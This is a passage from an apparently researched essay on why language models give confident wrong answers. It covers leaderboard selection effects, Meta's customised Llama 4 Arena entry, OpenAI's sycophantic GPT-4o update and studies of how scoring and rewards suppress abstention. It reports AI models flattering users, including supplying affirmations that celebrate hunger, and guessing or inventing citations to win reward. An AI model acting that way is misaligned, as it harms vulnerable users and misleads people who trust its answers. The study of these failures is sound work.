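Every score is based on a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. The highest of several scores will on average overstate the model's true standing, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

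LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This was correct, but a company still benefits from noise if it can publish the better of two scores. LMArena's better reply was that this benefit shrinks as new votes arrive, to about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested a much larger benefit, but the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena also pointed out that the simulation's result depended on an assumed spread of scores.

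The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Many of the critics worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had noticed that one of them seemed to appear less often than its rivals. LMArena answered that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It promised to state the policy more clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

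Fresh votes remove luck, but they don't remove a real advantage in pleasing voters. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests, and they scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena considers it a good thing that its site helps companies find their best models. It is good when voters recognise the better reply, but if they mistake confidence for accuracy, collecting more votes only repeats the mistake.

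When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which differed from the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena tightened its rules and wrote, in a statement reproduced by Birchtree, that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder.

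Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the matter, re-examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning reply had invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. Chiang and colleagues found much less disagreement, perhaps because the battles they examined were between unequal models.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts one case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

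OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could have measured what concerned them. It went with the users' ratings, and later called this the wrong decision.

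According to the same account, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block releases, so a model could reach users without improving on them. The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

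Flattery and confident error are different faults, and the episode doesn't show that the update led GPT-4o to make factual errors more often. But both can earn a thumbs-up from someone who can't immediately tell that the reply is bad.

### Whose preference is it?

Researchers wrote the exam scoring rule that gave caution no credit, but nobody wrote such a rule for the Arena. The pressure towards confidence came from visitors and paid raters. It would probably exist in some form even without leaderboards, because companies want customers to like their products.

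However, researchers and companies chose to rank and train models by preferences that nobody had checked. They did so partly because checking takes a long time. At three to five minutes each, fact-checking the Arena's first 240,000 votes would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours. A commenter on a blog post by Reiter (2025) offered a less charitable explanation, that the field "wants numbers" and doesn't much care whether they predict usefulness. Yet LMSYS changed its formula when it saw that longer answers were winning votes, so the organisers could correct for a bias in their voters once they had decided to measure it.

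## The argument that accuracy scoring sustains confident errors, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, three researchers at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that pretraining gives a model a tendency to make up facts, and that popular tests then give developers a reason not to remove it. The version that *Nature* published in April 2026 includes an experiment on scoring rules and the review in which nine of ten popular evaluations gave no credit for "I don't know".

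Scoring has a limited part in this account. OpenAI wrote in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The false statements come from pretraining, and scoring helps explain why so many survive the later training that should remove them.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It assigns a probability to every possible text, and training raises the probabilities of texts like those in its data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if all its training data is true and it has no errors to copy.

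Their proof compares writing statements with marking them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are drawn at random from all the plausible false ones. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements and m is the share of test items the model mislabels, then

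share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. When δ is small and false statements far outnumber true ones, the bound is close to 2m. In that case, a model that mislabels 10% of the test will write falsehoods about 20% of the time or more.

The proof counts the model's false output in two parts. Each false statement that the model labels valid makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. If the true statements that the model labels invalid make up a share b of the training source, they make up b/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives about the same share b of its own output to low-probability statements. At most V of those are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the true ones account for at most V/E of the output. The rest, at least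 b − V/E − δ, must be false. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

For a birthday the model has never seen, the bound is very close to the actual error rate. The best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It mislabels only the correct date, but that date makes up half the test, so the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

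The factor of two arises because true and false items each make up half of the test. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* instead attributes it to mistakes that accumulate as a model writes one word after another. Word order does not appear in the proof, so the same bound would apply to a system that produced whole sentences at once.

### What calibration means here

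In this theorem, calibration concerns the probabilities a model gives to texts, not the confidence it expresses to a user. For texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their share of the training source and their share of the model's output.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. The training objective, called cross-entropy, charges the model −log(probability) for each training text, so improbable texts cost more. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the texts above 1/E by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the slope of the average cost is

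(share of the output above 1/E) − (share of the training source above 1/E),

and the size of this slope is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the cost, so training still has an easy improvement to make. The condition is also weak. A model that knew nothing and gave every text the same probability would satisfy it.

Later training can worsen this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. They don't regard this as a defect in itself, because their theorem implies that a model that rarely wrote falsehoods would have to be poorly calibrated in this sense. They therefore hold that errors are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to broader claims of inevitability is a system that has a calculator and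 a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent errors, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala to study what happens when a model is not calibrated. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements that were not in its training data, and prove that a model with any innovation will very probably hallucinate. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

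That result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, a model trained on "Anna is Ben's sister" would have no more basis for "Ben is Anna's sibling" than for "Ben is Anna's grandfather". Real models can make such inferences, so they can safely produce some statements they have not seen. The assumption is more reasonable for statements about birthdays.

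### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues' best-known result concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from the rest of its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in that data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. This is true even though the model might remember every fact it has seen once. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 answers to questions about birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. Turing's estimate is that the next question from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. If many people come up only once, there must be many more whom the data missed.

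Let s be the share of training examples that are one-off facts, N the number of examples and W the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, W is 364. With a billion examples, s at 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

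In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating an unseen person's birthday as if it were drawn after training had finished. They can do so because the birthday has no connection with the training data. However the model has labelled the possible dates by then, its labels will be wrong half the time on average in the valid-or-invalid test, and the result follows from the general bound.

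The supplement also describes a model that comes close to this minimum, and it helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the training data wouldn't solve the problem. The model memorises every answer it has seen. When a question is new, it declines as often as writers in the training source decline that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, but how often it declines depends on what those writers knew. The writer of an obituary normally knows the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will give one too.

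The theorem assumes that answers are random and independent, that each has only one correct wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contains mistakes or users ask a different mix. Facts that are only partly arbitrary should cause fewer errors, since a model can often guess, for example, a person's nationality from their name.

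Some common errors need another explanation. Models have often invented academic references, although publications tend to be mentioned on many pages and so should rarely be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They attribute such errors to poor models, and give a simple example from the 1980s and 1990s, when many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. For "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", such a model's input is "out of" both times. It can't favor "her mind" in one case and "his mind" in the other, so on average it gets at least half of these endings wrong.

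Better models can remove this kind of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It reads text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and found one D.

### Why guessing wins under binary grading

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact. The second half of the argument is that binary grading lowers the score of a model that does this, because abstaining is never the best response. The model may be unsure which answer the grader will accept, but the list of possible answers is finite and at least one of them scores 1. The chances of scoring therefore add up to at least 1 across all the answers, so at least one answer has a chance p above zero. Giving that answer scores p on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining.

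A guess at an unknown birthday has only a 1/365 chance of being right, but under accuracy scoring its expected score is still higher than the zero for not answering. The same is true with access to a search engine, because guessing is still the better option whenever the search finds nothing.

This proves which policy earns the most points, but not that models adopt it. A model's score affects its behavior only if somebody trains or selects the model for that score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this throughout development, as they choose data, network designs and algorithms, but they don't measure how strong this pressure is.

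They also explain why adding a good test for hallucination might achieve little. Models once began too many replies with "Certainly", and one test could fix that because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But declining to answer loses points on nearly every exam that developers report, so a model that did it more often would gain on the new test and lose on nearly all the others.

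The main example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers ran each model twice, once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to make its best guess because only right answers earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
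| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about a twelfth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a full point deducted, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2, both lower than the zero a model would score by refusing every question.

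When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini. It had scored lower earlier because it withheld answers, so o4-mini's lead on the usual score was not evidence of greater knowledge.

### Stating the penalty in the question

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each question will be scored. They call this an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, which leaves the scoring unstated. They suggest instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above a given level, and telling it the points at stake. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose 3 points and "I don't know" would score 0.

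A test can also express a penalty for errors as a reward for abstaining. The reward version gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so an error scores −3 when t is 0.75. The two versions favour the same decisions, and Kalai and colleagues used the reward in their experiment because they found it simpler to explain.

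Error penalties are an old idea, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" cites Chow's 1970 work on them. Several exams have also used them, including earlier versions of the SAT. In the air-travel tests, SRI's engineers knew the penalty and set their system's threshold for answering to suit it. A language model can be given the penalty in its prompt and adjust its threshold for each question.

When a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, a model that often declines to answer wins under one penalty and a model that guesses more wins under another, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty in the question avoids this dispute, even if the penalty is arbitrary, because every model gets the same information and the same model could come first at every penalty level. Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of established tests such as SWE-bench to add these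 instructions to their existing questions instead of creating another specialised test.

### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

They ran an experiment to find out whether a developer who looked only at scores would adopt a method that reduces false answers. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice and compared its answers. If it judged them consistent, it gave the first one, and otherwise it said "I don't know".

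Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it. A penalty of 1 means a wrong answer lost one point.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
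| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The check reduced that share from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Gemini's accuracy fell by 10 points while its share of wrong answers fell by about 19, and a leaderboard based on accuracy would have shown only the drop in accuracy.

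The check raised every score under open rubrics. But the second column shows that a penalty was enough to make the check worthwhile, even when the models weren't told about it. Without a penalty, the check helped only when the rule was stated, and in that case the method had also changed. Because the instructions told the model never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the third column therefore come from a second attempt and aren't evidence about abstaining. This is a fair use of an open rubric, since a system can switch methods only if it is told the rule. Still, the table supports penalties more strongly than it supports announcing them.

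The announcement did affect the models' behaviour. Without any check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 had been abstaining on some questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when instructed to guess. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

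The experiment used a single test and one deliberately simple method to show which choice each scoring rule would favour. It involved no training and no developers.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation entirely. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can only continue patterns in text. It must always produce a next word, and it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. A low probability means that similar text was rare in training, not that the model has recognised that a fact is missing. On this view, rewards can change how a model phrases its answers but can't give it a basis for choosing which ones to withhold.

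They cite their own Licensing Oracle as evidence. It is a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. They tested it on facts about American rivers and about philosophers. No false answers got through in either set, whereas prompting and fine-tuning had left some.

The Oracle's perfect record follows largely from its design, since it passes only what its database supports. The record shows that an outside check can work where somebody has already written down the facts, but it doesn't rule out other ways to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues never claimed that better scoring would eliminate all errors. A model that must produce a next word can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" is also a series of words. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce those words, but say that it has no basis for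 determining when to do so.

The SimpleQA results suggest that GPT-5-mini could partly tell which questions it didn't know. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it attempted rose by 61.7 percentage points, but its overall accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. That figure is approximate because the two runs were separate, but a model with no usable sign of its own ignorance would be very unlikely to show so large a gap. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers.

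Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case about the limits of this self-knowledge. When GPT-5-mini answered rather than abstaining, it was still wrong more than half the time. The preprint's example of a system that never hallucinates, with its fixed database and calculator, looks more like Ackermann and Emanuilov's Oracle than like a chatbot. The example proves that errors aren't inevitable for every system, but it doesn't show how to build a model that answers open questions without making them.

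A related objection comes from the theory of computation. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to question 1 as something model 1 doesn't say, the true answer to question 2 as something model 2 doesn't say, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, whatever its design or training. They also use Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop to show that a model that tries to answer this question for every program must be wrong infinitely often.

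These proofs show that no model can know everything. The first counts "I don't know" as a hallucination if it differs from the true answer, and the second requires the model to say yes or no. Neither proof rules out a model that declines the questions it can't answer. Mohsin and colleagues list binary grading among the causes of hallucination, and don't treat the limits as a rival to the scoring explanation.

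### Would users leave?

Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, accepts much of the mathematics but doubts that a company could act on it. In an article republished by Live Science, he argues that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their queries. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," he said in a *Science* news story, *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

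Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate, based on the paper, of how often a chatbot would need to decline, but the paper contains no such estimate. The paper's 20% is a hypothetical figure for birthdays. Many requests, such as help with a cover letter, don't depend on obscure facts.

The general worry is reasonable, though. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments marked down refusals more than factual errors. Xing describes an air-quality project in Salt Lake City where people paid less attention to displays that flagged uncertain measurements than to displays that showed no uncertainty, even when the latter were wrong.

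A little evidence points the other way. When GPT-5 told a user in August 2025 that it didn't know and couldn't reliably find out, the user posted the reply with thanks and the post went viral, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'*. But one popular post is weak evidence of how customers would react to frequent refusals, and it may have spread because such replies were so unusual.

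Xing is also concerned about the cost of the extra computing needed to compare several possible answers. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment, for example, required generating two answers and comparing them, while a plain reply requires only one. He thinks the cost is justified in medicine, finance and logistics, but not for most consumers. However, GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions without any such check. OpenAI also argues that judging whether a model can answer a question can take less computation than answering it. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

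If Xing is right, incentives still explain why confident errors persist, but the incentives that matter most come from customers. Changing the leaderboards would then achieve much less than Kalai and colleagues hope, at least in consumer products.

### Users who state no penalty

Kalai and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own proposal to state the penalty for wrong answers in test questions. People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to follow the penalty rule in a test and still guess confidently when a user asks the same question without it.

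They reply that people make a similar distinction. Students guess more in exams than in everyday life, and an open rubric would let models learn to do the same. But a model also needs a sensible default for when nobody mentions scoring, and an open rubric doesn't test that default. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions when it had no instructions about scoring, which shows that a cautious default is possible.

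A good default would also depend on the subject. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study. They suggest that closed-rubric tests could use penalties suited to each question and so measure whether a model can identify the stakes. Somebody would then have to decide how harmful each error is, which is the problem that open rubrics avoid. Their scheme also does not allow for a reply such as "I would guess 1632", which is often what a careful person would say.

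### OpenAI chooses its own rewards

OpenAI, which employs or has employed three of the four researchers, has an interest in an explanation that spreads responsibility across the field. It also decides how to reward its own models, so it could penalise wrong answers in training without waiting for any leaderboard to change. Its published rules for model behaviour already rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. *Science* reported that some experts questioned how far OpenAI would follow its own advice.

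The affiliation doesn't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, and the code for the experiment is public. The main example, o4-mini, is also unflattering to OpenAI, which made the model. If only one company trains its models to be cautious, it may still look worse than its rivals in a table of accuracy scores, which is a reason to want the tables changed.

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, so the pressure from this headline score did not stop a developer from making a more cautious model. A developer that runs its own benchmarks could also avoid much of the conflict between scoring well and declining to answer by adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini, and it could still have declined to answer in ordinary use. The pressure is probably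 greater when an outside organisation runs the test and gives every model the same prompt with no mention of scoring.

Kalai and colleagues have shown that common scoring rules reward guessing, and have plausibly explained how this could shape models, but they haven't shown how much of any model's behaviour it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. A model that invents a birthday under binary grading might be responding to the reward, or might have invented it anyway.

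## Tests of whether scoring or training produces the errors

Kalai and colleagues blame confident errors on both pretraining and scoring. They make two claims about scoring. The first is that developers train models with rewards that favour guessing. The second is that developers choose those rewards, and decide which models to release, because of what public leaderboards count. Pretraining, training rewards and leaderboards are therefore three possible causes, and each leads to a different prediction.

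If the pretraining objective causes the errors, they should appear in models with only pretraining, and should be most common for facts that the training data rarely mentions. If the reward used in post-training causes them, changing only the reward should change how often a model abstains. If the community's scores cause them, developers should choose rewards and release models that improve those scores, and companies that face the same leaderboards should end up with models that are about equally cautious.

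All three explanations could be partly right. Researchers have tested the first two experimentally, mostly on small models. There is little evidence on the third, and almost all of it comes from observing what companies do.

### Facts that a model sees once

The theory predicts that a model will hallucinate more when more of the facts in its training data appear only once. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared.

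The first experiments used very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then produced 10,000 statements of its own. The share of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, from almost none when hardly any facts did to about half when all of them did.

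Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on made-up biographies. Hallucination again rose with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. The models learned only to predict text, without rewards for right answers or competition on a leaderboard, so scoring can't explain these errors.

According to the theorem, a badly calibrated model may hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns made models overconfident about some facts by repeating them during training. With the smallest T5, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. With GPT-2, late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. The theorem sets a minimum for errors and doesn't predict this difference.

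The 40% reduction would also be little help to someone asking a question. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination without specifying whom the model should write about, and repetition made it write more often about the people it had learned best. When they prompted it for a particular person's details, its error rate ended up about the same as before the repetition, while ordinary training kept lowering the rate.

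The journal *PNAS* published the paper in February 2026 and lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. The initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala, so the reviewers probably knew the theorem better than anyone but also had a stake in the result.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Older studies tested whether a pretrained model's confidence is a useful guide to whether its answers are correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether an answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. With the right prompt, this measure was better calibrated in larger models, as Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues recount in *AbstentionBench* (2025). OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 showed worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and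 training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

These studies measured a model's internal probabilities, which readers of its answers never see, so they do not show that pretraining produces an honest model and post-training spoils it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that models trained on human preferences were better calibrated in the confidence they stated in words than in their internal probabilities.

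Their own experiments show that a model can be overconfident before it is rewarded for right answers. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, to answer questions and give its confidence as a number. It got 39.7% right, with a calibration error of 53 points, about the same as if it had claimed to be 93% sure of every answer.

### Training that rewards only right answers

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, with reinforcement learning on problems that have an answer key and binary grading. If this reward encourages guessing, models should abstain less after this training.

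Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The most direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Training on example answers, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, mostly made the model better at abstaining, except when a question left out necessary context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse at abstaining.

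The study's more often quoted result is that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. That figure compares just two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because such fine-tuning also changes the examples a model learns from. The more telling evidence is that when one of these models had more room to reason, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Its written reasoning often expressed doubt and then ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states indicate that a problem can't be solved, yet the models fail to abstain.

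In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models on about 40,000 mathematics competition problems, telling each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of unanswerable problems fell from 30% to 8%. The other models also refused less often.

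The reward did reduce refusals, but roughly three quarters of the final failure rate was already present before this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried to answer 70% of the impossible problems beforehand and 92% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The same model's refusal rate rose to 85%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on a set of school word problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition. As with SQuAD 2.0, the model learned from the reward to recognise faulty questions, but it still earned nothing for admitting that it didn't know the answer to an answerable one.

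The training also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, which the model now refused 99% of the time. But all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so it is unclear whether the model learned to spot impossible factual questions or started refusing factual questions in general.

### Changing the reward and nothing else

A cleaner test keeps the model, the questions and the training method the same, and changes only the reward for abstaining. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL*, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows results on CRAG, a factual question-answering test in which the model could read retrieved documents. The thresholds in the table follow from the rewards.

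| Reward for abstaining | Break-even threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Every increase in the reward brought more abstentions and fewer wrong answers. Raising it from −1 to 0 lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the errors. This is the best evidence that the reward matters, because nothing else in the set-up can explain such a regular pattern.

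The training method explains why abstention vanished in the first row. It samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all earn −1 and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions fall below average and become less likely. Training can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely. If abstentions earn 0 instead, they score above average in any group that has wrong answers but no right ones, so training makes them more likely.

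The right-or-wrong reward did the most harm when the model had no documents to consult. Averaged over four tests, the original model answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 36.7%, but it also raised wrong answers to 63.3% and eliminated abstentions. Training with the three-outcome reward reduced wrong answers to 20.5%, but accuracy was 31.0%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked that model last of the three.

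Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead and kept the score for abstaining at 0. They trained a small model on hard mathematics problems. With no penalty, it got about 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by about one point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined about a third of the problems and got about 63% right. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained from every problem.

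The drawbacks of caution therefore depend heavily on how cautious a developer wants a model to be. A small penalty mostly removes answers that would have been wrong, but a very large one also removes many right answers, and few companies would want to sell the result.

### A reward for honest confidence

An assistant that isn't sure can give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues rewarded this behaviour directly. Their model states an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

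reward = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting that charges the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out at

p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted part is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows this for an answer with a 30% chance.

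| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average under a right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 | 0.30 |

If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, the ordinary reward is the same on average whether the model states 90% or 30% confidence. Under the new reward, stating 90% earns an average of 0.36 points less than stating 30%.

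A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score but scores 0 in total. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct scores p² on average, which is always at least as much. This would not hold with a logarithmic penalty, which also favours honest confidence. An honest attempt at 30% would then average about −0.31, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

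Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The table also gives averages for six other datasets not used in training.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
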